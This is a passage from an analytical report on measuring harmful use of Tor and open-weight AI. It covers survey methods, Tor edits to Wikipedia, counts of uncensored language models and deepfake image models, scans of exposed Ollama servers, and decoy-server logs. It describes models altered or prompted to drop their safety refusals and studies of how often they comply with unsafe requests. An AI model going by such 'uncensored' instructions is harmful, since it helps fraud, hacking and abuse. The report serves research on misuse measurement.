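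Nurmi and colleagues also criticise the survey paper for not analysing the concerns about CSAM that several respondents raised, and for not mentioning child abuse. The criticism is fair, because the study is about how people use onion services, but including these answers would not have shown how many people look for such material.

The survey is more useful for judging the Ahmia logs. Even in this unusually engaged group, only 46 per cent of respondents said they found onion sites through search engines, while 48 per cent used social networks and 46 per cent came across links while browsing.

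### Asking without exposing the respondent

Randomised response is a survey method for people who would take part but might lie about something shameful or illegal. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965. In a common version, each respondent uses a chance device, such as a spinner, to determine whether to answer truthfully or give a fixed answer. Only the respondent sees the result, so nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" is truthful. The researcher knows the probability of each outcome and can subtract the expected number of fixed answers from the total.

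Suppose that researchers ask 2,000 Tor users whether they have bought stolen data. The device tells them to answer truthfully with probability 0.75 and otherwise to say "yes", and 29 per cent say "yes":

| Instruction | People | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say "yes" | 500 | 500 |
| Answer truthfully | 1,500 | 80 |
| Both | 2,000 | 580 |

The researchers know that about 500 of the 580 came from the device. The other 80 came from the 1,500 people it told to be truthful, so about 5.3 per cent of the sample have bought stolen data. Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen (2019), in *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework*, give the general formula. If *p* is the probability of a truthful answer, *f* the probability of a forced "yes", and *y* the observed share of "yes" answers, the estimated share *s* and its standard error are:

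*s* = (*y* − *f*) / *p*

standard error = √(*y*(1 − *y*) / *n*) / *p*

With 2,000 respondents, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval is roughly 2.7 to 8.0 per cent. A direct question would have a standard error of only 0.5 points if everybody answered honestly. Randomised response would need about 14,500 respondents to match that.

The protection is also incomplete. In this example, about 107 of the 2,000 people have bought stolen data, and all of them say "yes" whichever instruction they get. Someone who says "yes" therefore has an 18 per cent chance of being a buyer, against 5.3 per cent for the whole sample, while a "no" shows that someone is not a buyer. Cautious people may therefore say "no" whatever the device tells them. If 50 of the 500 people told to say "yes" refuse, the estimate falls from 5.3 to 2.0 per cent, and if 80 refuse it falls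 to zero. Peeters and colleagues prefer a design that also forces some people to say "no", so that neither answer shows for certain whether someone is a buyer. This design is less precise, but there is some evidence that people cheat less.

Tests of whether the method produces more honest answers have had mixed results. *Controlling social desirability bias* cites a meta-analysis that found it more accurate than direct questions, but also several studies in which it made no difference or produced negative estimates. The meta-analysis mostly covered face-to-face and paper studies. Newer online studies have had mostly disappointing results, and a large survey of Tor users would probably have to be done online.

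Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested the method on people whose true behaviour they could check. They recruited 6,505 people online and offered a $2 bonus in one of two dice games. In one, participants rolled a digital die and reported whether it showed a six, while the software recorded the actual roll. In the other, they privately predicted a roll and then said whether they had been right, so the researchers could estimate cheating only from how many people claimed to have won. Participants then answered a question about whether they had been honest.

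Forced answers like those in the example did not reduce misreporting. In another variant, the crosswise model, people say only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same. This led more cheats to reveal themselves, but it also produced false confessions. False confessions distort estimates more when the behaviour is rare, just as a classifier's false alarms do when most sites are harmless.

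These results make randomised response a doubtful way to measure crime on Tor. Peeters and colleagues propose a digital spinner, but a suspicious Tor user may well assume that the website records where it stops. Randomised response also does not reach people who ignore surveys, so if Winter and colleagues had used it, their results would still have described only their volunteers.

### Edits to Wikipedia

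Beneficial use is harder to count than harmful use. No list of phrases identifies beneficial searches, and someone who reads about an illness in private leaves no trace that distinguishes them from someone browsing idly. Wikipedia is a partial exception because it keeps a public record of every edit, so other people can judge whether each one improved the article.

Wikipedia tries to block editing through Tor, but its block worked poorly for several years. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (Tran, Hill and colleagues, 2019) identified 11,363 edits to English Wikipedia that got through between 2007 and 2018. When an editor isn't logged in, Wikipedia publishes their internet address, which for a Tor user is the address of the exit relay. The researchers matched these addresses and the times of the edits against historical lists of exit relays. They also sampled equal numbers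 of edits from the same months by unregistered people not using Tor, registered people making their first edit, and established registered editors.

The four groups' edits to articles compared as follows. Other editors' decisions to undo an edit are from 2007 to 2013, and the assessments of damage are the researchers' own for the whole period:

| Group | Edits that others undid | Edits judged non-damaging |
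|---|---|---|
| Tor users | 41.1% | 70.1% |
| Unregistered, without Tor | 30.3% | 72.1% |
| First edit from an account | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| Established accounts | 5.5% | 92.7% |

The assessments of damage are a better measure of an edit's quality than whether it was undone, because the assessors did not know who had made each edit. Wikipedia's editors could see the address each edit came from and may have undone good edits because they came from Tor. Only 7.6 per cent of the explanations they left mentioned anything like this, but they left no explanation for more than half of the edits they undid.

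Much of the gap in the first column came from disputes. Tor users often undid other people's changes, and others then reversed more than two-thirds of those reversals. When the researchers excluded Tor users' reversals, the remaining Tor edits survived about as often as first edits from new accounts. Tor users also broke Wikipedia's rule against undoing changes to the same page more than three times in a day. The researchers found 30 cases among the Tor edits and 13 across the three comparison groups. The Tor figure is probably an undercount because a user can switch to a different exit relay.

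Tor users wrote more about politics, technology and religion than other groups of Wikipedia editors did, which fits the idea that people seek anonymity for controversial subjects. *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) examined Tor edits in detail and found that many followed Wikipedia's norms. But NYU Tandon's press release *Tor users* overstated the quality of Tor users' contributions by calling them "just as valuable" as those of other groups, since established editors did much better.

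The 70.1 per cent does not measure the beneficial share of Tor use, because the assessors assumed good faith unless they saw signs of damage and so counted trivial changes that helped nobody. The sample also includes only people who got past a block. Casual users may have given up, while banned editors with a grudge and committed activists may have kept trying. Tor users who were logged in are missing because the researchers could not identify them. The 11,363 edits come to about three a day, while the network carried an estimated 100 million first connections a day to ordinary websites in 2018.

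The comparison between groups is more informative than the rate of damage itself. About 30 per cent of unregistered people's edits damaged articles when made through Tor, compared with 28 per cent without it, which suggests that Tor itself added little vandalism to editing. This result can't be extended to activities such as drug dealing, for which there is no similar comparison group.

### Repression and Tor use

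Many defences of Tor rest on its value to people living under repressive governments. In *Tor, what is it good for?*, Jardine (2016) tested whether Tor use is higher in more repressive countries, using data from 157 countries for 2011 to 2013. Jardine measured use by adding up each country's daily Tor user counts over a year and dividing the total by its number of internet users, and measured repression by adding two Freedom House scores, for a total between 2 (freest) and 14 (most repressive).

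The relationship was U-shaped, with Tor use highest in very free and very repressive countries and lowest in between. Jardine argues that people in free countries can use Tor with little difficulty or risk, while people in repressive ones need it to avoid censorship and surveillance. People in countries between these extremes are less free to use Tor than the first group and need it less than the second.

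The study treats bridges, Tor's unlisted entry points, separately from ordinary relays. Jardine's simplest equations give these yearly totals per 100,000 internet users:

| Repression score | Example | Through bridges | Through ordinary relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Canada | 154 | 28,800 |
| 7 | Guatemala | 16 | 10,200 |
| 10 | Venezuela | 59 | 8,000 |
| 14 | Uzbekistan | 264 | 15,600 |

Bridge use clearly rises at the repressive end of the scale, but bridges account for less than 2 per cent of total Tor use even there. People in the freest countries used Tor through ordinary relays nearly twice as much as people in the most repressive countries. The U shape remained after Jardine controlled for factors such as wealth, education and internet access, although it was not always statistically significant for relays. Repression explained about 5 per cent of the differences between countries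 in bridge use and 12 per cent in relay use in the simplest equations.

The bridge figures don't show what share of use is beneficial, because a government that blocks Tor's public relays blocks them for everyone, and a drug buyer in such a country needs a bridge as much as a dissident does. If the 16 in the middle of the scale represents use unrelated to repression, then repression accounts for the other 248 of the 264 in the most repressive countries, or 94 per cent, but those 248 may include drug buyers as well as people escaping censorship or surveillance. Jardine acknowledges that the data don't reveal people's motives. The data support the claim that repression increases demand for ways round a block, but not any estimate of how many people use them to read banned news.

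## Model repositories: counts of published models and downloads

Each model in a public repository has a page that describes it and usually shows its number of downloads. Researchers have used these pages to count models that seem intended for harm. Language models altered not to refuse requests make up about 0.4 per cent of all models on Hugging Face, the largest repository, and probably less than 2 per cent of downloads. On Civitai, a repository for image models, more than a third of the widely downloaded variants of one model were made to depict a particular real person. These figures count what people publish and download, so they are at least as indirect a measure of what people do as the crawls of onion sites.

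### What counts as a download

Hugging Face counts downloads on its own servers. According to its *Models Download Stats*, it adds one download for every request for certain files chosen for each model, by default a small settings file called config.json. This includes requests for only information about the file, which a program might make to check that a saved copy is still current. A server that restarts ten times a day can therefore add ten downloads without fetching the model again.

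The counter misses other downloads altogether. In a forum thread called *Downloads not being tracked*, a user who publishes LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a larger model, found that Hugging Face counted downloads for some of them and not for others, probably because people download the add-on without a settings file. For compressed copies in the GGUF format, which suits ordinary home computers, Hugging Face counts every file downloaded, as a reply in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing* explains. Someone who downloads a model in ten compressed sizes may therefore add ten downloads.

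Hugging Face shows the public only two download totals for each model, one for the past month and one for all time. In 2026 users noticed that some all-time totals were falling from one day to the next, but could not establish why. Organisations can buy more detailed logs from Hugging Face and use them to count distinct downloaders, but only for models they publish themselves.

Even an exact count of downloads would be a poor measure of use. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Muah.AI as one of several services that run on uncensored models. Muah.AI reportedly has over 14,000 active users, and its operators could serve all of them from a single download. By contrast, the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, have it load a small model called OPT-125M whenever they test new code, which produces a steady stream of downloads that reflect almost no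 use.

### Five years of downloads from Hugging Face

The best denominator based on model and download counts comes from Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the team used its internal records, which outsiders cannot see. They counted at most one download per user per model per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. Excluding these models removed more than half of the 1.88 million models but only 2.4 per cent of the downloads. The remaining 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025.

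The daily limit removes many automated requests, but a program that loads the same model every morning still adds 365 downloads a year, while a person who saves one copy and uses it every day adds one. Old models attract most of this automated traffic, so Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation for their main rankings. A later revision of *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that without this cut-off, older models for sorting and searching text and images take up far too much of the total. It also states that downloads do not directly measure deployments or requests, and uses them as a rough guide to relative attention and reuse.

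Many of the 2.2 billion downloads are irrelevant to most questions about misuse. Among the most popular models, about half of the downloads went to models that only convert text or images into numbers, which other software uses for searching and sorting. About 22 per cent went to models that generate text and 19 per cent to models that generate images. To calculate the harmful share of chatbot downloads, researchers should therefore divide by less than a quarter of the total.

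Compressed copies also make download counts harder to interpret. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models to run on home computers or in particular programs accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads of recent models. To measure a developer's influence, Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit such downloads to the original model. The same rule would credit downloads of an altered copy of Meta's Llama to Meta, but a study of harm needs to distinguish altered copies from the original.

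### Image models of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, looked for published variants of image models that generate pictures of identifiable people. By the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 variants that their creators had tagged "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. The researchers did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, and relied on the variants' names, tags and descriptions.

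Few uploaders openly stated that their variants were for sexual images, which Civitai's rules forbade for real people. Only 77 variants had the tag "nude", but 4,998 had the tag "sexy". Of the hundred most downloaded, 97 depicted women, mostly actors and musicians, and 14 depicted performers in adult films. Other variants depicted little-known people, including someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A small group of accounts uploaded a large share of the variants. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded any, one had uploaded 975.

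These figures don't give a share because there is no matching total for Civitai. To estimate a share, Hawkins and colleagues took a narrower sample from both repositories, made up of 15,349 variants whose names showed that they derived from Stable Diffusion or Flux, two popular families of image models. They dropped rarely downloaded variants and labelled the rest by hand as deepfakes, sexual, both or neither. Of the 2,083 deepfake variants, 96 per cent depicted women.

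| Family and repository | Deepfakes, share of variants | Deepfakes, share of downloads | Sexual, share of variants | Sexual, share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 11.2% | 8.5% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Flux, Civitai | 35.3% | 21.0% | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 0.3% | 0.05% | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 14.5% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 12.6% |

Counting downloads instead of variants lowers the deepfake share in every row and raises the sexual share, in one case nearly fourfold. The most likely explanation is audience size. A deepfake variant interests only people who want pictures of a particular person, while a general sexual model can serve anyone who wants sexual images. On Civitai, Flux deepfake variants averaged 665 downloads, compared with 1,367 for other Flux variants.

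Part of the gap may come from how the two sites count downloads. Civitai's figures cover a model's whole lifetime, so newer variants have had less time to collect downloads, and the deepfake variants were newer on average. Deepfakes made up 44 per cent of the Flux LoRAs uploaded to Civitai in December 2024, a higher share than in earlier months. Hugging Face's figures cover a single month and miss some LoRAs. On Civitai, 80 per cent of the "Celebrity" variants were LoRAs. If deepfake variants on Hugging Face are also mostly LoRAs, its deepfake shares are probably too low.

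The two categories also differ in how strongly they indicate harm. Most of the sexual models need not depict real people, and their images are often legal. The deepfake variants are more troubling because Hawkins and colleagues found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented. Still, one person might download a deepfake variant to make a harmless fan portrait and another might use the same file to make thousands of sexual images, and each would count as one download.

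### Language models altered not to refuse

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) looked for language models altered in this way by searching Hugging Face names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 entries for text-writing models, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. That total leaves out 837 of the entries, about a tenth, whose download figures were unavailable.

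Lin and colleagues searched with similar words and the names of well-known models, and found 17,104 candidates by July 2025. They then trained a classifier to use each model's ancestry, because a model descended from an uncensored one, or trained on data known to contain harmful material, is probably uncensored too, even if its description doesn't mention it. On models whose status they already knew, the classifier was right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for a plain keyword search. It labelled 11,598 of the candidates (68 per cent) uncensored, but this share doesn't apply to published models in general because the search was designed to find uncensored ones.

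The two studies found fairly similar numbers of models but very different numbers of downloads. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in all, more than four times Sokhansanj's total. Much of the difference arises because Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, including models that never had them. Their most downloaded examples include seven unaltered models, three from the French company Mistral and four older research models (GPT-J and three sizes of GPT-Neo). These seven account for 73 million downloads, or 40 per cent of the total.

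The shares below are out of about 2 million models and 2.2 billion downloads. The last column is based on the assumption that text-writing models made up 22 per cent of all downloads, the same share as among the most popular models.

| Count | Models | Share of all models | Downloads | Share of all downloads | Share of text-model downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | 0.4% | 43 million | 2.0% | 9% |
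| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | 0.6% | 179 million | 8.2% | 37% |
| Lin and colleagues, without the seven ordinary models | 11,591 | 0.6% | 107 million | 4.9% | 22% |

Estimates for the same repository in the same summer therefore range from 0.4 to 37 per cent. All the download shares are probably too high, because the numerators come from Hugging Face's public counter, which includes repeated requests, while Longpre and colleagues removed most repeats from the denominator. Sokhansanj's comparison is fairer because it uses the public counter for both figures. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as all 8,608 altered models together. Sokhansanj's count is also closer to what most people mean by an altered model, although the keyword "roleplay" must include some models that nobody altered to stop them refusing requests.

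The number of altered models has grown quickly. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, puts the number of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. It cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those altered in other ways. However, 6,000 is at most 0.3 per cent of the models on Hugging Face.

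The number of models can also rise tenfold without a tenfold rise in use, or even in alterations. One account, mradermacher, had published 1,593 of the entries that Sokhansanj found. Compressed copies made up 47.5 per cent of the entries but received only 10.1 per cent of the downloads, so excluding them would reduce the number of altered models far more than the number of downloads. Removing cloned sites similarly changed the results of onion crawls.

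### From an altered model to a harmful use

In two studies, altered models complied with unsafe requests more often than ordinary ones. Sokhansanj put 50 such requests, on subjects such as fraud, disinformation and crime, to 20 altered models and 5 ordinary ones. The altered models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests on average and the ordinary ones with 19.2 per cent. Lin and colleagues used a different set of requests and found a similar gap, with rates of 69 per cent for altered models and 23 per cent for ordinary ones.

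That shows how the models respond to requests, but not what people request. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that unrestricted models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter of NCITE said that police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. The evidence of harmful use in NPR's report is just as anecdotal. Someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls was recommended a tool that alters models.

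Lin and colleagues also looked for services built on uncensored models. They found 52 websites, 229 open-source programs and 32 listings on underground forums. The forum listings mostly concerned erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. But the researchers count all sexual role-play and storytelling as "cybercriminal activities". Some of the services offered role-play involving children. Erotic fiction about adults, however, is legal in many countries, so treating the study as a count of crime would wrongly include people who read such fiction legally.

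Ordinary models can also do harm. *Guardrails Under Test*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports a trial in which researchers asked AI models with working safeguards to help prepare terrorist acts. Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help. Other harmful requests give a model no reason to refuse, because a fraudulent bank letter may read exactly like a real one.

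Sokhansanj's compliance rates allow a rough estimate of how much altered models might matter. Let *x* be the fraction of all harmful requests that people send to altered models. The altered models' share of the harmful requests that succeed is then:

0.80*x* / (0.80*x* + 0.192(1 − *x*))

If harmful requests followed downloads, the share sent to altered models, *x*, would be about 2 per cent, and those models would account for 8 per cent of the successes. But people with harmful aims have a reason to seek out altered models. If they sent 19 per cent of their requests to altered models, those models would account for half of the successes; at 50 per cent, they would account for about 81 per cent. Altered models could therefore make up a small share of downloads and still account for a large share of the harm. Nobody has measured *x*, and the compliance rates are also uncertain, since one of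 the five ordinary models complied with 39 per cent of the requests and the others with 18 per cent or less. Some of the requests also tested Chinese rules on political speech, so a model that "failed" may only have answered a question that a dissident might ask.

### Removals and private copies

A repository's catalogue changes when its owners change their rules. In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to depict real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Two months later, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded over 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues had found only 197 deepfake variants there in December 2024, though they had searched more narrowly. A researcher tracking only one of the sites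 would have mistaken the move for a decline in deepfake models on Civitai's figures, or a sudden boom on Hugging Face's. Neither change would show whether people were making more or fewer deepfakes, because copies already downloaded still worked.

Removals also distort download histories. Longpre and colleagues could include only models that were still public when they collected their data, so their history omits all earlier downloads of deleted models. Suppose a repository has recorded 100 million downloads, 5 million of them of harmful models, and then deletes the models responsible for 4 million of those 5 million. Its history now shows 1 million harmful downloads out of 96 million, or about 1 per cent instead of 5. The more harmful models a repository removes, the more its history understates how often they were downloaded.

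The count also misses copies hosted elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. Private sharing is even harder to trace, and it probably matters most for the worst material. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai for making photorealistic images of children, which the site forbids. Civitai reported that it was removing between five and ten models designed for producing CSAM each month and had blocked 400 attempts to upload such models, though the people who made the blocked models still had them.

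## Scans of model servers left open to the internet

Some people who run an open-weight model on their own machine leave it reachable from the internet, sometimes without realising it. Most scans have found between 10,000 and 20,000 such servers at a time. A scan shows which models a server offers and sometimes what instructions its operator has given them, but hardly ever what users ask them. In the best-known study, researchers judged that 7.5 per cent of the operator instructions they could read might enable harm. Given that result, the harmful share of the models on these servers could be anywhere from about 2 to 77 per cent.

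### How a private server becomes visible

Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, accepts requests on a numbered channel, port 11434. By default it listens only on 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, so no other machine can connect. Somebody who wants to reach the model from a second computer can change this address to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on all the machine's network connections. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that tutorials routinely recommend this setting, and that the usual way of running Ollama in Docker, a system for packaging software, has the same effect. Ollama has no built-in password check, so any stranger can then use the model unless a firewall or home router blocks the port.

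A scanner tries the port at each of the roughly four billion addresses in IPv4, the older internet numbering system. When Ollama responds, the scanner requests its version and a list of the installed models. It can also request each model's details, which include its capabilities, such as reading images or operating other software, and any system prompt saved with it. A system prompt is the operator's standing instructions to the model, for example to act as an assistant for a particular shop. A scanner can't see instructions that an application sends with each request instead of saving them with the model. Many applications work this way, as Zenity Labs, a security research group, saw on its own test servers.

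### 175,108 hosts in 293 days

The best-known scan is SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, which the research arm of the security company SentinelOne published in January 2026 with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. Most of the observations came from a small part of the hosts:

| Times observed | Share of hosts | Share of observations |
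|---|---|---|
| Once | 36% | Under 1% |
| 2 to 100 | 51% | About 23% |
| More than 100 | 13% | About 76% |

SentinelLABS says the persistent hosts generate most of the activity, but each observation shows only that a server was switched on and reachable, so scanners could find a server 300 times even if nobody used it.

At least 201 hosts, about 0.1 per cent of the total, had a standard "uncensored" system prompt, which tells the model to ignore its safety restrictions. Their share of observations could be 0.003 per cent if scanners saw each of the 201 once, or 0.7 per cent if they saw each as often as the average persistent host. SentinelLABS calls the count a lower bound because it covers only prompts that the scan could read. The count also misses models retrained not to refuse, which need no such prompt. But operators may remove restrictions for legitimate reasons, so the 201 are not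 necessarily all harmful.

The total of 175,108 is also much larger than the number of servers open at any one time. Xu and colleagues scanned daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses, but an average of 13,254 on a given day. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on a single day. Some of these belonged to servers that ran briefly, and others may have belonged to servers whose addresses changed.

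Some of the servers are also decoys, which security researchers set up to record what intruders do. In *Ollama Drama* (2025), Censys reported finding Ollama on 21,100 hosts in September 2025. More than half were on one Amazon network, and over 70 per cent of the hosts there appeared to run 49 or more services, which hardly any real server does. Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. SentinelLABS doesn't mention removing decoys from the later study.

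The count depends even more on the method used. TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online* reports that Cisco Talos, another security group, found just over 1,100 Ollama servers through the search engine Shodan. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) used a different search engine, FOFA, and found 155,423 in April 2025. Xu and colleagues' direct scans that month never found more than 16,821. Outdated entries in FOFA can't easily explain the gap, because three-quarters of the 384 services that Hou and colleagues tested returned a list of models, which would imply about 117,000 working servers. The denominator for any harmful share of "all exposed servers" is therefore uncertain by a factor of nine or more.

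### The 7.5 per cent figure

The 7.5 per cent figure comes from a Reuters article, reprinted by Carrier Management (2026), about the SentinelLABS and Censys study. According to the article, the researchers could read the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and determined that 7.5 per cent of those could enable harmful activity. *Silent Brothers* contains neither number and does not explain how the researchers judged the prompts. Reuters lists kinds of misuse they had in mind, including hacking, fraud and CSAM, but gives no criteria. It is therefore unclear whether they counted prompts for violent fiction or for testing a company's own defences as harmful.

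The 7.5 per cent refers to models, not hosts. The average host offered three or four models, so the harmful prompts could be on a few servers with many models each or on many servers with one each. The figure also describes what the prompts could enable, but an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), labelled "AI generated", presented this as a finding that hackers were already exploiting thousands of models for crime.

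### Bounding what nobody could see

The 7.5 per cent leaves out the models whose prompts the researchers could not read. Suppose they can read the prompts of 250 out of 1,000 models and judge about 19 of those models harmful. The harmful share of all 1,000 is then between 1.9 per cent, if none of the other 750 is harmful, and 76.9 per cent, if all of them are. This range assumes that the researchers judged the visible prompts correctly.

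The range is as wide as the share of prompts the researchers haven't read, just as it is for requests that hosting companies can't see. Here it is 75 percentage points, and scanning more servers doesn't narrow it. To narrow it to ten points, the researchers would have to read 90 per cent of the prompts.

The only other way to narrow the range is to assume something about the unseen models:

| Harmful share among unseen models | Overall harmful share |
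|---|---|
| Zero | 1.9% |
| Half that of visible models | 4.7% |
| The same | 7.5% |
| Twice as high | 13.1% |
| Five times as high | 30.0% |
| 100 per cent | 76.9% |

Applying the 7.5 per cent to all the models assumes the third row, but there is little reason to expect the two groups to be alike. Many of the unseen models may have no saved prompt because their operators installed them and changed nothing, which would make a harmful setup less likely. Others get their instructions from an application with each request, and an operator with something to hide might well prefer that. The upper limit is implausible because it would require every untouched copy to be set up for harm, but the scan provides no evidence for choosing among the other rows.

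The lower limit is also somewhat uncertain. If the researchers caught every harmful prompt but also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the harmless ones, the true share of harmful prompts among those visible would be about 2.6 per cent, and the lower limit would fall from 1.9 to 0.7 per cent.

In 2025, Censys tried to learn more by querying the models. It sent each of the 10,600 servers two questions about the model's purpose and prompt. About 1,500 answered at least one. The most common replies were stock introductions, such as DeepSeek-R1's name and maker. A few replies suggested a purpose, including one that quoted scripture and several that offered help with mental health. These replies are weak evidence because models often generate false information about themselves. One reply identified the model as ChatGPT running on GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has never published.

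### Servers that leaked their users' prompts

One scan did reveal what people were typing. In March 2025 the security company UpGuard (2025) looked at servers running llama.cpp, another program for using open-weight models. The program has a debugging page that shows the current or most recent prompt, and operators had left this page open to the public on 117 of about 400 exposed servers.

Most of the servers were barely in use. Fifty showed the same stock test question about quantum physics, 44 showed no prompt, and a handful contained other tests. The three with by far the longest prompts were chatbots for erotic role-play, and two of these were busy. UpGuard read their prompts once a minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios, five of which involved fictional children.

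The harmful share again depends on what is counted. The two servers with this material were 1.7 per cent of the 117, while the five scenarios were 4.6 per cent of the 108. UpGuard doesn't say how many messages those five contained. Most of the other servers were idle, so the two busy chatbots probably account for most of the messages on all 117. One more busy server, used for translation or homework, could therefore have halved any estimate of the harmful share by message.

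### What strangers ask of decoy servers

Decoy servers give researchers a view of strangers' requests, which a scan can't provide. *OllamaDrama* describes the largest academic study of this kind. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, ran four imitation Ollama servers for 84 days from June to September 2026 and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Nearly 80 per cent only asked for the version or for information about the models. About 56,000 contained something for a model to answer:

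| Type of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 31,703 | 56.8% |
| Repeating or reversing a word or number | 7,223 | 12.9% |
| Meaningless text and simple connection tests | 7,186 | 12.9% |
| Questions about the model or its server | 4,148 | 7.4% |
| Greetings | 2,988 | 5.4% |
| General knowledge and creative writing | 2,008 | 3.6% |
| Programming | 51 | 0.1% |
| Plainly harmful requests, such as drug recipes | 19 | 0.03% |
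| Everything else | 493 | 0.9% |

The table mostly describes how people check whether a server works, so it doesn't show that only one request in 3,000 to an open server is harmful. The decoys had no model behind them. Two gave fixed replies, and the other two could also do simple sums and repeat words. Somebody looking for a free model sends a test question first and, if the answers are poor, leaves before asking for anything they want.

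Other signs of intent don't appear in the prompts either. Of the 3,832 requests to install a model on the decoys, 501 were for models altered not to refuse, a far higher share than such models have of downloads on Hugging Face. But all 3,832 came from 45 addresses, so a few programs may have produced most of them. Other visitors tried to steal passwords or make the server mine cryptocurrency. Those are attacks on the server, and would count as harmful uses of a model only under a very loose definition.

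Requests to decoys are even more concentrated in a study by GreyNoise, a company that sells information about internet attacks. It recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, and 80,469 of them came from two addresses within eleven days. Their most common messages were "hi" and a question about the number of states in the United States. GreyNoise attributed these sessions to a professional attacker building a list of targets. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) saw the same question in other decoy logs and thought the senders wanted open models to use, not necessarily to exploit. The requests fit both explanations.

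Two more studies found much the same pattern. Zenity Labs logged tens of thousands of similar checks from hundreds of addresses between February and June 2026. Its decoys also attracted harmful use in spring 2026, when three operators tried to run offensive hacking tools through them. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) report receiving 24,192 requests in eight weeks, with 71 per cent of the addresses sending only one. They warn that a single decoy site can't support claims about the wider population.

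The amount of abuse measured also depends on whether unauthorized use counts. Using a stranger's server without permission may be unlawful even if the prompt is harmless, such as a request for a poem. The prompts strangers sent to these decoys were almost entirely harmless, but nearly all of this use apart from research scans could count as abuse because it was unauthorized.

Most security companies sell protection against such abuse, so they have a commercial reason to prefer the second view. GreyNoise calls all its sessions attacks, and Censys ends its 2025 article by advertising its products. This calls for more caution about their interpretations than about their counts. Censys halved its own total by removing decoys, and Xu and colleagues, who work at a university, found a yearly total close to SentinelLABS's.

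### Why exposed servers don't represent local use

Scans miss most of the ways people run models privately. Xu and colleagues write that scans miss servers behind firewalls, home routers and password-protected gateways, as well as those on non-default ports. Censys, which scans all ports, found more than a quarter of its Ollama servers on a non-default port. A laptop that runs Ollama with its default settings does not appear in scans.

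The servers that appear in scans probably differ from those that don't. Xu and colleagues could find a hostname for 43 per cent of the addresses, and of those, 57 per cent belonged to cloud and hosting companies and about 22 per cent to home internet or telecoms providers. SentinelLABS put telecoms networks at 56 per cent of hosts under one classification and 32 per cent under another, so it isn't clear how many exposed servers are in people's homes. Exposed servers also over-represent careless operators and those who want to share a model. Careful criminals and hospitals with patient records would both keep their servers closed, and nobody knows which omission matters more.

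The same bounds show that a scan can reveal little about local use as a whole. Suppose one in a hundred locally run models is exposed, and researchers can read the prompts sent to a quarter of the exposed models. They then see prompts from 0.25 per cent of all local models. Even if they are right that 7.5 per cent of those prompts could enable harm, the share across all local models could be anything from 0.02 to 99.8 per cent.

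## Logs of companies that host open-weight models

Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers receive the full text of every request, which a scan of exposed servers almost never reveals. In 2025, roleplay accounted for about 52 per cent of the tokens that open-weight models processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to such companies. This figure comes from sorting requests by topic, which doesn't show whether a request was harmful. Researchers have labelled harm in some other collections of chats, but these are old or cover only closed models. Hosts' logs also don't cover models that people run at home.

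### What a host can record

A request to a hosted model often passes through several companies. Many apps send their requests to a gateway, a service that offers hundreds of models through one connection and forwards each request to a company that hosts the chosen model. The app's developer, the gateway and the host each might or might not keep the text.

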